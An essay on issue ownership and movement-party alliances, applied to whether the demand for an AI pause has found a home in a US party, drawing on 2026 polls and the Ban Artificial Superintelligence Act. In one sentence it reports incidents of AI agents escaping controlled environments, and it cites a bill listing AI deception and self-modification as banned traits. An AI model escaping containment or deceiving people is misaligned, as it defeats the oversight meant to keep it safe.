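# What a party home gives a policy cause: issue ownership, movement-party alliances and the demand for an AI pause

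## What it means for a cause to have a party home

People who want a new law can seek support from legislators of every party, or they can ask one major party to adopt the law as its own demand. Political scientists have studied the second approach through research on "issue ownership", which concerns parties' reputations with voters, and on the alliances parties form with social movements. Suppose many people tell pollsters they agree with a cause, but few choose a candidate because of it. A party could provide candidates who run on the cause and leaders who bring its bill to a vote. But the party's opponents would then oppose the cause too, including some who had previously agreed with it.

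The demand for an AI pause is a current example. Such a pause would be a legally enforced halt to the development of the most advanced AI systems, usually until developers meet stated safety conditions. The Los Angeles Times, in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), reported an AP-NORC survey in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said "too fast". Few respondents thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. People who find the pace too fast may not support a legal halt, and may not change their vote over it, so the survey shows that the worry is common but not how strong it is.

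### Issue ownership

Issue ownership is a party's lasting public reputation for handling an issue best or caring about it most. *Issue ownership* (The Monkey Cage, 2009) gives the examples of tax cuts, which US voters generally associate with Republicans, and environmental protection, which they generally associate with Democrats.

Issue ownership began as an alternative to the "spatial" model of elections, in which parties take positions and each voter chooses the nearest one. Van der Brug (2017), in *Issue Ownership*, recounts that researchers who read campaign platforms found few direct clashes of position. Parties mostly stressed the topics on which they had a good reputation and said little about the rest. Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie built a theory of party competition on this finding and introduced the term in 1983. By their definition, as given in *The Conceptualisation and Measurement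 of Issue Ownership* (Walgrave, Tresch and Lefevere, 2015), a party owns a type of issue when voters associate the party with it because of good performance in government. Their theory holds that elections are decided by salience, or how important an issue is to voters at a given time. Budge and Farlie could predict aggregate results fairly well from the themes that dominated the news.

Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, developed the American version of the theory. He defines ownership as a reputation for being better able to "handle" a problem, meaning to resolve it, which a party earns through "a history of attention, initiative, and innovation" on such problems. He examined the presidential elections from 1960 to 1992, using the content of news reports, voters' own answers about which problems were important, and the vote. Candidates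 stressed different problems, election outcomes varied with the problems that concerned voters, and those concerns influenced individual votes even after accounting for the standard predictors. A party therefore has a reason to avoid issues on which its rival has the better reputation and to keep talking about those on which its own is better. This continued attention is one thing a cause might hope to get from a party.

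Petrocik's definition combines ability and commitment, which Walgrave and colleagues separate. A party has competence ownership of an issue if voters think it would handle the issue best, and associative ownership if voters link it with the issue, whether or not they think it competent. In surveys from Norway, Belgium and Switzerland, individuals' answers about the two correlated only weakly, though the overlap is probably larger in a two-party system. Associative ownership also takes longer to win. A party can improve voters' view of its competence by talking about an issue a great deal, but in the experiments that Walgrave and colleagues review, doing so could not take an associative link away from a rival and sometimes strengthened it. Years of attention can create a link where none existed, which is how the Swiss People's Party, once a small agrarian party, became the associative owner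 of immigration. If AI has no established owner, neither American party would have to dislodge the other, though a link would presumably still take years to form.

Van der Brug would drop the competence part. He argues that voters tend to call a party competent when they already prefer it or agree with its policy. Stubager and Slothuus (2012), in *What Are the Sources of Political Parties' Issue Ownership?*, tested how far this is true with a survey of 4,018 Danes after the 2007 election. Party loyalty was the most important influence on perceived ownership for most of the four issues they examined. Voters' own attitudes and their view of how well things had gone also had independent effects. So did their sense of which party represents which social group, which the survey could test on taxation and the distribution of wealth. A party's reputation on an issue therefore reflects more than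 party loyalty, but loyalty still accounts for a good deal of any single poll result, so we learn little when Democrats say they trust Democrats on AI.

Petrocik also distinguishes short-term from long-term ownership, which matters for anyone planning beyond the next election. Wars, unemployment, inflation and corruption under one party can give the other what he calls a "lease", a short-term ownership that follows from performance in office. Petrocik and colleagues (2003) add in *Issue Ownership and Presidential Campaigning, 1952-2000* that neither party automatically owns such issues; candidates claim credit in good times and assign blame in bad ones. Long-term ownership rests on the stable social groups that support a party and on their place in political conflict. In the AP-NORC survey, 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's performance on AI. That might give Democrats a lease,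 but they would lose it if voters blamed a Democratic administration for the next AI accident, unless a group the party depends on had by then made the issue its own. Daniel Schlozman calls a movement that reaches such a position an "anchoring group".

Even long-term ownership is less secure than the word suggests. *Three concepts of issue competence* finds that voters' ratings of a party's performance change as much on the issues the party owns as on others. According to van der Brug, Budge himself came to think the ownership metaphor "perhaps misleading", because parties cannot disown their issues and have to make the best of them. This may reassure a cause's supporters, because the party can't easily drop their issue, but the party may still do very little about it.

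### Sponsorship, adoption and credit

Three events are easy to confuse: some members of a party sponsor a demand, the party adopts it, and voters come to credit the party with the issue.

Sponsorship takes only a few legislators, who can introduce a bill, hold a press conference and collect co-sponsors without their leaders promising anything. Adoption means that the party's leaders commit the party to the cause's demand. A cause has a party home when a major party has adopted its demand and keeps that commitment, so a promise that leaders quietly abandon after one election would not count. Credit, or issue ownership, depends on how voters see the party, and it may come years after adoption or never.

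An episode from December 2025 shows the distance between the first two. Republicans were trying to stop states from regulating AI. In a poll for the advocacy group Demand Progress, 56% of Democratic and 62% of independent likely voters wanted the Democratic leaders in Congress to fight the attempt. Asked about it, the party's leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, said that the matter "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet", as Common Dreams reported in *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI*. The party's voters had a clear preference, and the party as such had made no commitment. (The dispute concerned state regulation. Nobody was asking Jeffries for a pause.)

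A party can also get credit on an issue without adopting a movement's demand. Political scientists often distinguish "valence" issues, on which everyone shares the goal and parties compete over who pursues it best, from "position" issues, on which parties disagree. Van der Brug points out that the difference depends largely on how abstractly the issue is stated. Everybody wants a clean environment, but people disagree about whether to give up economic growth for it. The same is true of AI. In the AP-NORC survey, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A pause is one way to do that, but it would require large sacrifices. A party could therefore gain ownership of AI as an issue by promising to keep it under control through testing rules and liability law, while still opposing a pause.

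### What a cause could gain

A cause can gain four things from a party home, and each gain is the difference between what the cause has with a party home and what it would have had without one.

Votes here means citizens' votes. The cause gains if, on balance, more people vote for candidates committed to its demand, or support the demand itself in a ballot measure or a poll. The net change matters because a party that adopts the demand can persuade its own followers but also repel the other party's. If three million Democrats move toward a demand and two million Republicans move away, the net gain is one million, but even that may help little if those Republicans live in the districts that decide the majority. If the party gains votes for unrelated reasons, public support for the cause hasn't grown, although the extra votes may change who controls Congress.

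Money is easier to count but also easier to misinterpret. New donations to the cause's organizations are a gain, and so is new spending on candidates because they back the demand. Money that existing supporters redirect from the cause to the party is only a transfer. The count should also subtract what opponents raise in response, or at least report it.

I use "organization" to mean what remains after an election: members, trained staff, local chapters, and allied groups willing to work on the cause when it is not their main concern. A rally crowd or a long mailing list counts only if some of those people are still active a year or two later.

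Legislative priority is the floor time, leadership effort and bargaining weight that a party gives to a bill. A bill has priority only if leaders give it something they could have used for another bill, such as a week of debate or a concession in budget talks, so introducing it is not enough. The goal of the cause is a law, but laws are best recorded separately, because a party can give a bill the highest priority and still fail to pass it.

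### Why growth after adoption proves little

Party leaders prefer demands that are already gaining supporters, donors and attention, because those causes have something to offer in return. Such causes would probably have kept growing for a while anyway, so if a movement's membership doubles in the four years after a party adopts its demand, we cannot tell from that figure alone how much the party added. This selection problem affects all four returns.

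California's tax revolt shows how hard it can be to separate a party's history from a cause's. In 1978 the state's voters amended its constitution to strictly limit property-tax increases. Egan notes in *Partisan Priorities* that the initiative's champion, the activist Howard Jarvis, had worked with state Republicans on tax limits since the late 1960s, and that Governor Ronald Reagan had sponsored a failed measure to reduce income taxes in 1973. The party and the cause had developed together for about a decade, so it would be odd to pick one year as the date of adoption and credit the party with everything afterwards.

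Selection can also make adoption by a party look worse for a cause than it is. A cause that has failed to win over both parties may turn to one of them as a last resort. If the cause then stagnates, it might have stagnated sooner without that party.

No single comparison solves this, but several help:

- One can compare growth after adoption with the trend before it. If donations were already rising by 10% a year, only the rise above that rate is a candidate for the party's contribution, and it should begin at about the time of adoption.
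- One can follow the same people over the years. Killian and Wilcox did this for abortion. In several short-term panels of the National Election Studies, Democrats who opposed abortion were significantly more likely than other Democrats to become Republicans, while Republicans who supported abortion rights were not likely to become Democrats. Repeated interviews establish that the opinion came before the change of party, which a single survey can't do. They don't rule out that these Democrats also differed from the rest in religion or region.
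- One can set adopted causes beside similar ones that no party took up, or the same cause in states and countries where the parties behaved differently. Jochim (2012), in *The Making of Partisan Issues*, traced 18 issues in Congress from 1975 to 2004 and found that partisanship varied considerably between issues and within the same issue over time. Without such variation there would be nothing to compare.
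- For legislation, one can look at the same bill before and after control of a chamber changes hands. If the party's position stayed the same, a change in the bill's fate owes more to the majority's powers than to any new enthusiasm for the cause.

The most convincing cases would be those where a party adopted a demand for reasons unrelated to the cause's strength, such as the result of a close leadership contest. These cases are rare, so most estimates of what a party home gives a cause will have to rely on weaker comparisons.

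### The American rules of passage

In the United States, a bill that a party has promised must pass both chambers of Congress and get past the president. The majority party in each chamber has agenda control, the power to decide which bills reach a vote. In the House of Representatives, a simple majority can then pass the bill. In the Senate, opponents can block it by refusing to let debate end, a tactic known as the filibuster, and it takes 60 of the 100 senators to stop them. *Under pressure from President Trump, can the filibuster survive 2026?* (KIOS, 2026) explains that the majority could abolish this rule by a party-line vote. Senators hesitate to do so because they expect to be in the minority again one day.

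Making a bill a top priority can achieve little against this rule, as a voting bill showed in 2026. President Trump said he would sign no other legislation until Congress passed the SAVE America Act, which requires proof of citizenship in elections. His party held 53 Senate seats, and Democrats were united against the bill. The majority leader, John Thune, said there weren't enough votes to get round the filibuster and called this "a function of math", according to AP's *Thune says Senate to consider voting bill but pushes back on demands* (2026). The same rule gives a minority some bargaining power. KIOS reported that spring that Senate Democrats had withheld votes on homeland security funding and so got Republican senators to separate the immigration agencies' money from the rest.

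Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. It is for measures that change federal spending or revenue, so a legal halt to AI development would fit it poorly.

Congress can override a presidential veto with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. From January 2027 Democrats will control both chambers under a Republican president. Shutt and Figueroa report in *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader* that the new Senate majority will have 56 seats and will soon debate changing the filibuster. Trump has said that he is open to deals and expects to veto many bills. He has also opposed slowing AI development, arguing that China would gain an advantage. If every Democratic senator voted for a pause, the bill would need four Republican senators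 to end debate under the present rule and eleven to override a veto. Abolishing the filibuster would remove the need for the four, but an override would still require eleven Republican senators and a two-thirds vote in the House.

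## How to tell whether a party has adopted a cause, tested on AI

A party can adopt a cause and get credit for it years apart, so finding out whether the cause has a party home requires both a record of what the party's legislators and leaders have done and surveys of the party's reputation. The record matters more, because polls can't establish that leaders have made a commitment. Polls can show whether voters have noticed the commitment and what they credit the party with.

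### What the survey questions measure

Pollsters usually measure competence ownership by asking which party would handle an issue best, or which party people trust to do a better job on it. Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch (2012) objected in *The Associative Dimension of Issue Ownership* that most definitions of issue ownership included the associative part, but no existing survey question measured it.

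They wrote one for the Belgian elections of 2009. They asked people which party they "spontaneously think about" when they think about an issue, and reminded them that this need not be the party whose position they found most compelling. The reminder gave people a reason not to name their favorite party automatically. Respondents could also answer that no party came to mind.

A representative panel of 908 people in Flanders and 787 in Wallonia said which party came to mind for each of ten issues. The two regions have separate party systems, so the survey amounts to two tests. On the environment, 87% of the Flemish and 85% of the Walloon respondents thought of the Greens. Social security, unemployment, immigration and taxes also had an uncontested associative owner in both regions. Culture in Flanders is a rough example of an issue without an owner. There, 25% of respondents said that no party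 came to mind, and only 24% named the Socialists, the party named most often.

Walgrave and colleagues also put both kinds of question to a larger web panel of 6,624 Flemish voters, which was not representative. To measure competence, they asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how suitable each party was to deal with an issue. The party a person rated highest counted as the owner, with ties allowed. On the environment, 95% associated the issue with the Greens, but only 59% gave them the top rating for competence, compared with 35% for the Liberals and 28% for the Christian Democrats. Many voters therefore associated the environment with the Greens but rated another party at least as competent.

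In the web panel, competence ratings correlated strongly (0.68) with how much people liked a party's ideas in general, while associations hardly correlated with it at all. Answers about association are therefore less likely to reflect party loyalty. But a party can also come to mind for reasons the voter dislikes. Associations made a difference to the vote only among people who considered the issue important, and then usually by no more than a few percentage points.

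Stubager (2018), in *What Is Issue Ownership and How Should We Measure It?*, is more critical of the standard "best at handling" question. He defined issue ownership for the individual voter and then tested the question with experiments inside a nationally representative panel survey. He concluded that it lacks validity, meaning it does not properly measure what researchers take it to measure. He also found it partially redundant and recommends replacing it.

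The 2026 polls on AI measure which party voters trust on the issue or think would handle it better. Asking which party comes to mind when people think of AI might give a different result, but that result could be hard to interpret because people could name a party for opposite reasons. Some voters would probably think of Republicans first because President Trump promotes AI so loudly, and others would think of Democrats because the party's progressives want to restrict it. A campaign for a pause would learn more by asking which party comes to mind when people think of halting development of the most advanced AI.

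### How long reputations last and how parties change them

A single poll cannot show that a reputation is lasting. In *Three concepts of issue competence*, Green and Jennings deal with this by separating ownership from two other things that change the same poll numbers. One is performance, when voters revise their view of how a party is handling a particular issue. The other is what they call "generalised competence", a mood in which voters rate a party better or worse on all issues at once.

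To isolate ownership, they compare a party's issues with one another instead of comparing the party with its rival. They rank up to thirteen issues by the party's average rating on each in every election cycle. A party gains an issue when it climbs at least two places, from the middle third of the ranking into the top third, and stays there for at least two cycles where data exist. A loss is the same movement in reverse. One advantage of ranking is that a party's supporters, its opponents and independents tend to agree on its relative strengths, even though they disagree about how good the party is.

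Even by these strict criteria, ownership changes fairly often. The environment became the Democrats' best issue in the 1992–1996 cycle and stayed among their top four through 2012, while welfare and housing fell from first place to fifth. Defense fell from first to eighth among the Republicans' issues after 2008. Seeberg, who collected ratings on 35 issues from national election studies in 17 countries, judged ownership to be fairly stable. Both findings can be true, because parties can keep most of their issues for decades and still lose a few important ones.

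Stiers and Dassonneville (2024), in *How parties can shape their competence reputations*, extended Seeberg's data to 130 parties in 108 elections between 1969 and 2019. They followed each combination of party and issue over time, which controls for permanent differences between parties, such as size. When a party gave one more percentage point of its manifesto to an issue, the share of voters who thought it most competent on that issue rose by about 0.10 percentage points. The gain was almost 0.18 points for opposition parties and not significant for governing parties. Governing parties' reputations depended on results instead. When unemployment fell by one point, their reputation on unemployment rose by about 1.9 points, or 2.6 if they held the labor ministry.

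These are correlations, and parties also tend to talk about issues on which they already look good. Stiers and Dassonneville therefore ran an experiment in the Netherlands in March 2023. They asked 1,600 people which of two invented parties, with randomly varied features, would better handle the issue that mattered most to them. Each person made this choice twice. Attention again had a strong influence, with people preferring the party that made the issue its main concern. They were less likely to choose a party on the extreme left or right. The experiment provides little evidence about performance, because respondents seem to have misunderstood that part of the description.

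This suggests that Democrats could slowly improve their reputation on AI by talking about it. Based on the estimate for opposition parties, raising AI from nothing to a tenth of the platform would gain them less than two percentage points. The finding about extreme parties is weaker evidence against a pause than it may seem, because it concerns a party's overall left-right position, and the effect of an extreme position on a single issue was not significant. Divided government also makes these findings harder to apply, since a party that controls Congress but not the presidency is not fully in government or in opposition.

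### What the 2026 polls say about trust on AI

At least five polls in 2026 compared the parties on AI, and their results look contradictory. Newsmax reported a March NBC News poll in which the parties were almost level and most voters chose neither. A Fox News poll in April put Democrats ahead by five points. Axios's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* reported a September New York Times/Siena poll that put Republicans ahead by two. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats the same month, but its free summary gave no percentages. The AP-NORC survey, which KSAT also covered, came at the end of September.

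| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Democrats | Republicans | Neither | Both the same | Named one party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | February 27 to March 3 | 1,000 registered voters | 19% | 20% | 33% | 24% | 39% |
| Fox News | April 17 to 20 | 1,001 registered voters | 51% | 46% | – | – | 97% |
| New York Times/Siena | September | voters | 40% | 42% | – | – | 82% |
| Rasmussen Reports | September 16, 17 and 20 | 1,074 likely voters | ahead | behind | – | – | – |
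| AP-NORC | September 24 to 28 | 2,140 adults | 23% | 21% | 39% | nearly 20% | 44% |

Most of the apparent contradiction comes from differences in the answers the polls offered, as the last column shows. When people could answer "neither" or "both the same", only 39% and 44% named a party, compared with 97% and 82% in the Fox and Siena polls. It is unlikely that most Americans formed a preference between March and April and lost it again by late September.

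The effect is clearest among the parties' own supporters. In the Fox poll, 84% of Republicans said their party would handle AI better. In the AP-NORC survey, only about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats said so of their own party, and roughly 3 in 10 in each group said neither. The polls were five months apart and sampled different populations, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison suggests that when people can choose only between the two parties, a good deal of ordinary party loyalty is counted as trust on AI.

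None of the leads with published figures is large. Each party's share has a three-point margin of error, and the margin for the gap between two shares in a two-way choice is nearly twice that, so Fox was right to call its five-point lead no clear advantage. Siena's lead is only two points. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster whose firm helped conduct the NBC poll, called the issue "up for grabs". By comparison, the highest competence score Stiers and Dassonneville found was 97%, for the US Democrats on the environment in 2016. Question wording varies too much between election studies to take that number literally, but a well-established reputation should still show up when a pollster offers "neither" as an answer.

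Only the Rasmussen result might point to a Democratic lead on AI, and generalised competence could plausibly explain at least part of it. Alongside that result, Rasmussen ran headlines saying that Democrats had widened their lead in the midterm forecast to eight points and now also led on national security. If voters were rating Democrats better on everything, the party's rating on AI would have risen too, and AI might still have been one of its weaker issues. To find out, one would have to rank AI against the party's other issues in the same poll, using Green and Jennings's method.

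Worry about AI has moved between the parties much more than trust has. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans whether AI's growing role in daily life made them more concerned than excited:

| Year | Republicans and leaners more concerned | Democrats and leaners more concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% |

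Until 2024 Republicans were clearly more worried about AI than Democrats. In Pew's survey of June 2026 Democrats were more worried for the first time, mainly because concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats after 2023 and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. The share of Democrats who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years also rose, from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican share stayed at around 70%.

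The NBC and AP-NORC polls give little sign that voters have begun treating AI as a Democratic issue, even though Democrats have come to worry about it more. Democrats trailed by one point in March and led by two in September, and in both polls "neither" was much more popular than either party. A worried Democrat can easily doubt that Democratic politicians would do any better. The change in worry may still matter in the longer run, because it gives Democratic leaders more reason to take up the issue. It also makes it harder for Republican leaders to follow them, since the most conservative Republican voters have been moving the other way.

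All five polls predate the November election, and the parties' reputations may have changed since, as they can even during a campaign. A later lead should count as ownership only if it appears in a poll that offers "neither" as an answer, exceeds the sampling error, and lasts for more than one election.

### Five signs in a party's conduct

A party that adopts a cause has to make sacrifices for it, some larger than others. A legislator gives up very little by sponsoring a bill. Getting most of the party's legislators to support it is harder, since some of them represent places where the demand is unpopular. If the leaders publicly promise to act, opponents can attack the promise and supporters can later demand that they keep it. A plank in the platform puts the demand on record for the whole party, and floor time for the bill takes days away from other bills. These five signs are worth checking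 in that order, because many causes get only as far as the first.

For the AI pause, the bill to check is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House). Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it on September 3, 2026 and unveiled it on September 23. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

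The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, which the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* defines as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause less capable but still advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set up safety rules and a process for reviewing models. People who violated either provision could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through agreements and export controls.

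The sponsors seem to have changed the definition. A one-page summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Under that wording, developers of existing models might have had to worry about the permanent ban. The later definition is narrower, but Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also prohibits systems with "precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Once the pause ended, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI.

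The bill's temporary part is an AI pause. A party whose leaders committed to the bill would have adopted the demand for a pause and gone beyond it, because the bill's ban on superintelligence has no end date. A party could also adopt the pause without the ban.

**Sponsors.** The bill meets the first sign because it has sponsors in both chambers. The press release named only two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Not every organization worried about AI endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary".

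No Republican signed on to the bill at its launch, though some Republicans have sponsored other limits on AI. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It has one Democratic and one Republican cosponsor, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). AI safety bills therefore have sponsors in both parties, a small advantage that the cause might lose if Democrats adopted the pause.

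One test is whether most of the party's legislators support the cause. With 56 seats in the new Senate, Democrats would need 29 senators behind the bill for most of them to support it. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which organizes the party's left wing in the House, so the bill starts with a natural group of supporters there. But a launch by one senator and the leader of a faction is far from majority support in the party. Cosponsorship is an imperfect measure of support, because some legislators sign bills they know will never reach a vote, and others who would vote for a bill never sign it. A roll call would be better evidence, but there hasn't been one.

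**Leaders' commitments.** President Trump clearly opposes a pause. In September he told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported. He also ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", apparently unaware that superintelligence already had a specific meaning. This could confuse future polls, because voters who hear of a "superintelligence ban" may now think it means a ban on all AI. His administration does have AI safety policies. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions a June executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. That order is compatible with developing AI as fast as possible.

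Democratic leaders are harder to place. Hakeem Jeffries said in December 2025 that even the dispute over state regulation had not reached the leadership. When Sanders and Casar presented their bill nine months later, they argued that it should be a top priority if Democrats won Congress, which was a request to the leaders. Roll Call quoted no endorsement from Jeffries or from Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate. It did quote Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, who wanted an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which is much less than a pause.

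Two Democratic governors who may run for president in 2028 also took up AI that month. Wes Moore of Maryland published a plan to regulate it, and Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Fortune describes both moves as part of a rush by possible candidates to show that they take AI seriously. Progressives want those candidates to go further, and Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that they consider the ban a top priority for the party's presidential contenders as well as for Congress. Prominent Democrats had begun to compete over AI before the election, but mostly over how to regulate it, and only the progressives were asking for a halt.

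**The platform.** American parties write their platforms at the national conventions in presidential election years. The current ones date from 2024, two years before the bill, so the lack of a pause plank is weak evidence either way. The next are due in 2028. The coming presidential primaries matter because a nominee who had promised a pause would strongly influence the platform and become the party's most visible leader. To count as adoption, the plank would have to promise a halt, for instance by stopping the training of advanced systems until a federal agency has approved safety rules.

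**Floor time.** Republicans controlled both chambers in 2026, and AP considered the bill unlikely to pass. Hawley's bill had not had a floor debate by June either, even though his own party set the schedule. In September, after incidents in which AI agents had escaped controlled environments, ten of the 435 House members, from both parties, asked their leaders to fast-track pending AI oversight bills, which only the leaders could do.

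From January 2027 the Democratic leaders will decide what reaches the floor, so they can no longer blame a Republican majority for inaction. The next few months will be unusually informative. Bills that have not passed expire with the old Congress, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs with a new list of cosponsors, which anyone can count by party. Leaders customarily reserve the lowest bill numbers for their own priorities, and they decide early which committees will hold hearings. A hearing would be a modest sign that the party has adopted the cause, since it takes no floor time. A scheduled debate and vote would be a much stronger sign, even if the bill failed.

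Some Democrats sponsor the pause, and the leader of the Republican Party opposes it. By this test, the public record from before the election does not show that the pause has a party home.

### Data centers and the pause

Democrats could still come to own AI as an issue without adopting a pause, probably most easily through data centers, the buildings that house the computers that train and run AI. People often object to data centers for reasons unrelated to the dangers of AI, such as their effect on the local environment. Newsweek's scorecard shows the two parties differing far more on data centers than on AI safety.

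The AP-NORC survey found a similar pattern. Most Democrats and most Republicans considered it important to keep AI under human control. They disagreed more about the government's other priorities. Democrats were more likely to stress limiting environmental harm, and Republicans economic growth and competition with China. A dispute about data centers sets these priorities directly against each other. It also gives candidates a local project to support or oppose, which a pause on frontier development does not.

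Some legislation connects the AI pause with opposition to data centers. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a bill that would prohibit the construction of new AI data centers. The bill's findings quote an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and an appeal by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence. A legislator might vote for the moratorium because of those warnings or because constituents do not want a data center nearby, and the vote alone would not show which.

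A ban on new data centers and a pause would affect AI development differently, however. The ban would limit the growth of computing power in the United States, but companies could keep training more capable models in the data centers they already have. A pause would stop that training wherever American law applies, but would not necessarily stop anyone from building a data center for other uses. If Democrats take a clear lead on AI in later polls, supporters of a pause should therefore ask which part of the issue voters have in mind. A reputation earned by fighting data centers might help a pause bill a little, for instance by making Democratic legislators more comfortable opposing AI companies, but it would not oblige their leaders to bring the bill to a vote.

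## When parties take up movements, and what they ask in return

Party leaders seldom commit to a difficult demand out of sympathy alone. *When Movements Anchor Parties* (2015), by the Johns Hopkins University political scientist Daniel Schlozman, examines what they want in exchange by following five American movements that tried to ally with a major party. According to his summary for Princeton University Press (2015), organized labor formed a lasting alliance with the Democrats from the New Deal onward, and the Christian right formed one with the Republicans from the late 1970s. The Populists of the 1880s and 1890s and the antiwar movement of the 1960s could not make an alliance work. The abolitionists gained a place in the Republican Party but could not keep it once Reconstruction, the attempt to remake the South after the Civil War, collapsed.

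### The exchange

In *How to Take Over a Political Party*, Schlozman told Engler and Engler that a movement that wants lasting power over the American government has to persuade an existing party, because election rules in the two-party system put small parties at a disadvantage. In countries with proportional representation, a movement can found its own party, as workers and environmentalists did in Europe.

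A movement offers a party votes, either from its own supporters or through the money and networks it controls. Parties used to reward campaign workers with government jobs. When they lost control of those jobs, they had to rely on outside groups for money, time and contacts, and the groups could demand policy in return. According to McCarty and Schickler's *On the Theory of Parties* (2018), Schlozman calls this exchange "ideological patronage".

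A party allies with a movement when its officials expect the movement to help them win office. Agreeing with the movement isn't enough, and neither is the movement's popularity if it can't turn sympathizers into votes or campaign work. People in the middle ranks with close ties to both sides do much of the negotiating. Sidney Hillman, for instance, led the clothing workers' union and advised President Franklin Roosevelt.

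Resistance comes mainly from groups already in the party that the newcomers threaten. Among the Democrats of the 1930s, these were white southerners committed to segregation. The Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a new federation of factory workers' unions, was entering the party together with Black voters in the North. According to McCarty and Schickler, southern leaders understood that this alliance endangered segregation, and they sponsored antilabor laws to weaken it. But the southerners could not keep the newcomers out, because northern state parties wanted their help winning voters.

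In return, the movement gives up some of its demands, some of its more confrontational tactics and often its radicals. It also has to be careful about what it says in public, since its words can now hurt its allies. Schlozman's clearest example is labor's break with its Communist-led unions in the late 1940s, which deprived it of many of its most dedicated organizers. The CIO expelled eleven unions in 1949 and 1950, partly because of its alliance with the Democrats. Several of these unions had supported Henry Wallace's third-party campaign in 1948, while the CIO worked for President Harry Truman. But a 1947 law already required union officers to swear that they were not Communists, and the Cold War would have made the connection damaging anyway.

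### Why two alliances lasted

Labor and the Christian right could both rely on institutions that people belonged to for reasons other than elections. Unions and churches met regularly, collected money and had personal ties to their members, so they could help in one campaign after another. Each movement also found a party that expected the alliance to help it win.

The Populists had voters but lost their independence before securing much in return. Their People's Party won about 8.5% of the presidential vote in 1892. Four years later it endorsed the Democratic nominee, William Jennings Bryan. The Democrats had adopted the Populists' demand for silver coinage but not their more radical ones, such as public ownership of the railroads. Bryan lost, and the People's Party soon collapsed.

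The antiwar movement had the opposite problem. Many of its activists rose in the Democratic Party, but they brought no organization that could hold the party to a less military foreign policy. Schlozman therefore counts the movement as a failure. Waging Nonviolence's *Should we disrupt the Democratic Party or try to take it over?* objects that the movement helped end the Vietnam War and the draft, and may have discouraged later wars for a time.

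Schlozman counts the abolitionists among the failures, even though the Constitution has banned slavery since 1865, because their influence on the Republican Party did not last and the party stopped protecting the rights that Black southerners had won. Whether lasting influence is the right standard depends on the demand. A movement that wants a single irreversible act may need a party for only a few years, but a pause in AI development would need protection for as long as it was supposed to last.

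Schlozman studied only five cases and chose them knowing how they ended, which makes it easy to find resources that seem to explain why an alliance lasted. The movement for same-sex marriage fits his argument poorly, because it won a great deal without anchoring a party. He attributes its success to cultural persuasion and admits that he might have given it bad advice. His argument applies better to movements that want to change who holds power than to those that mainly need to change how the public sees a group of people.

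### Who runs the party

Schlozman assumes that party officials can decide whether to accept a movement. Political scientists disagree about how much choice these officials really have.

David Karol's *Party Position Change in American Politics* (2009) describes parties as coalitions of groups with intense preferences, managed by politicians. Karol distinguishes three ways a party changes position: a group already in the coalition changes its mind, politicians bring in a new group, or politicians experiment with an issue on which no organized group has a strong stake. How fast the party moves and how stable its new position is depend on which of these happens. He also finds that sitting politicians change their positions far more often than earlier scholars recognized, so a party can move on an issue without replacing its legislators.

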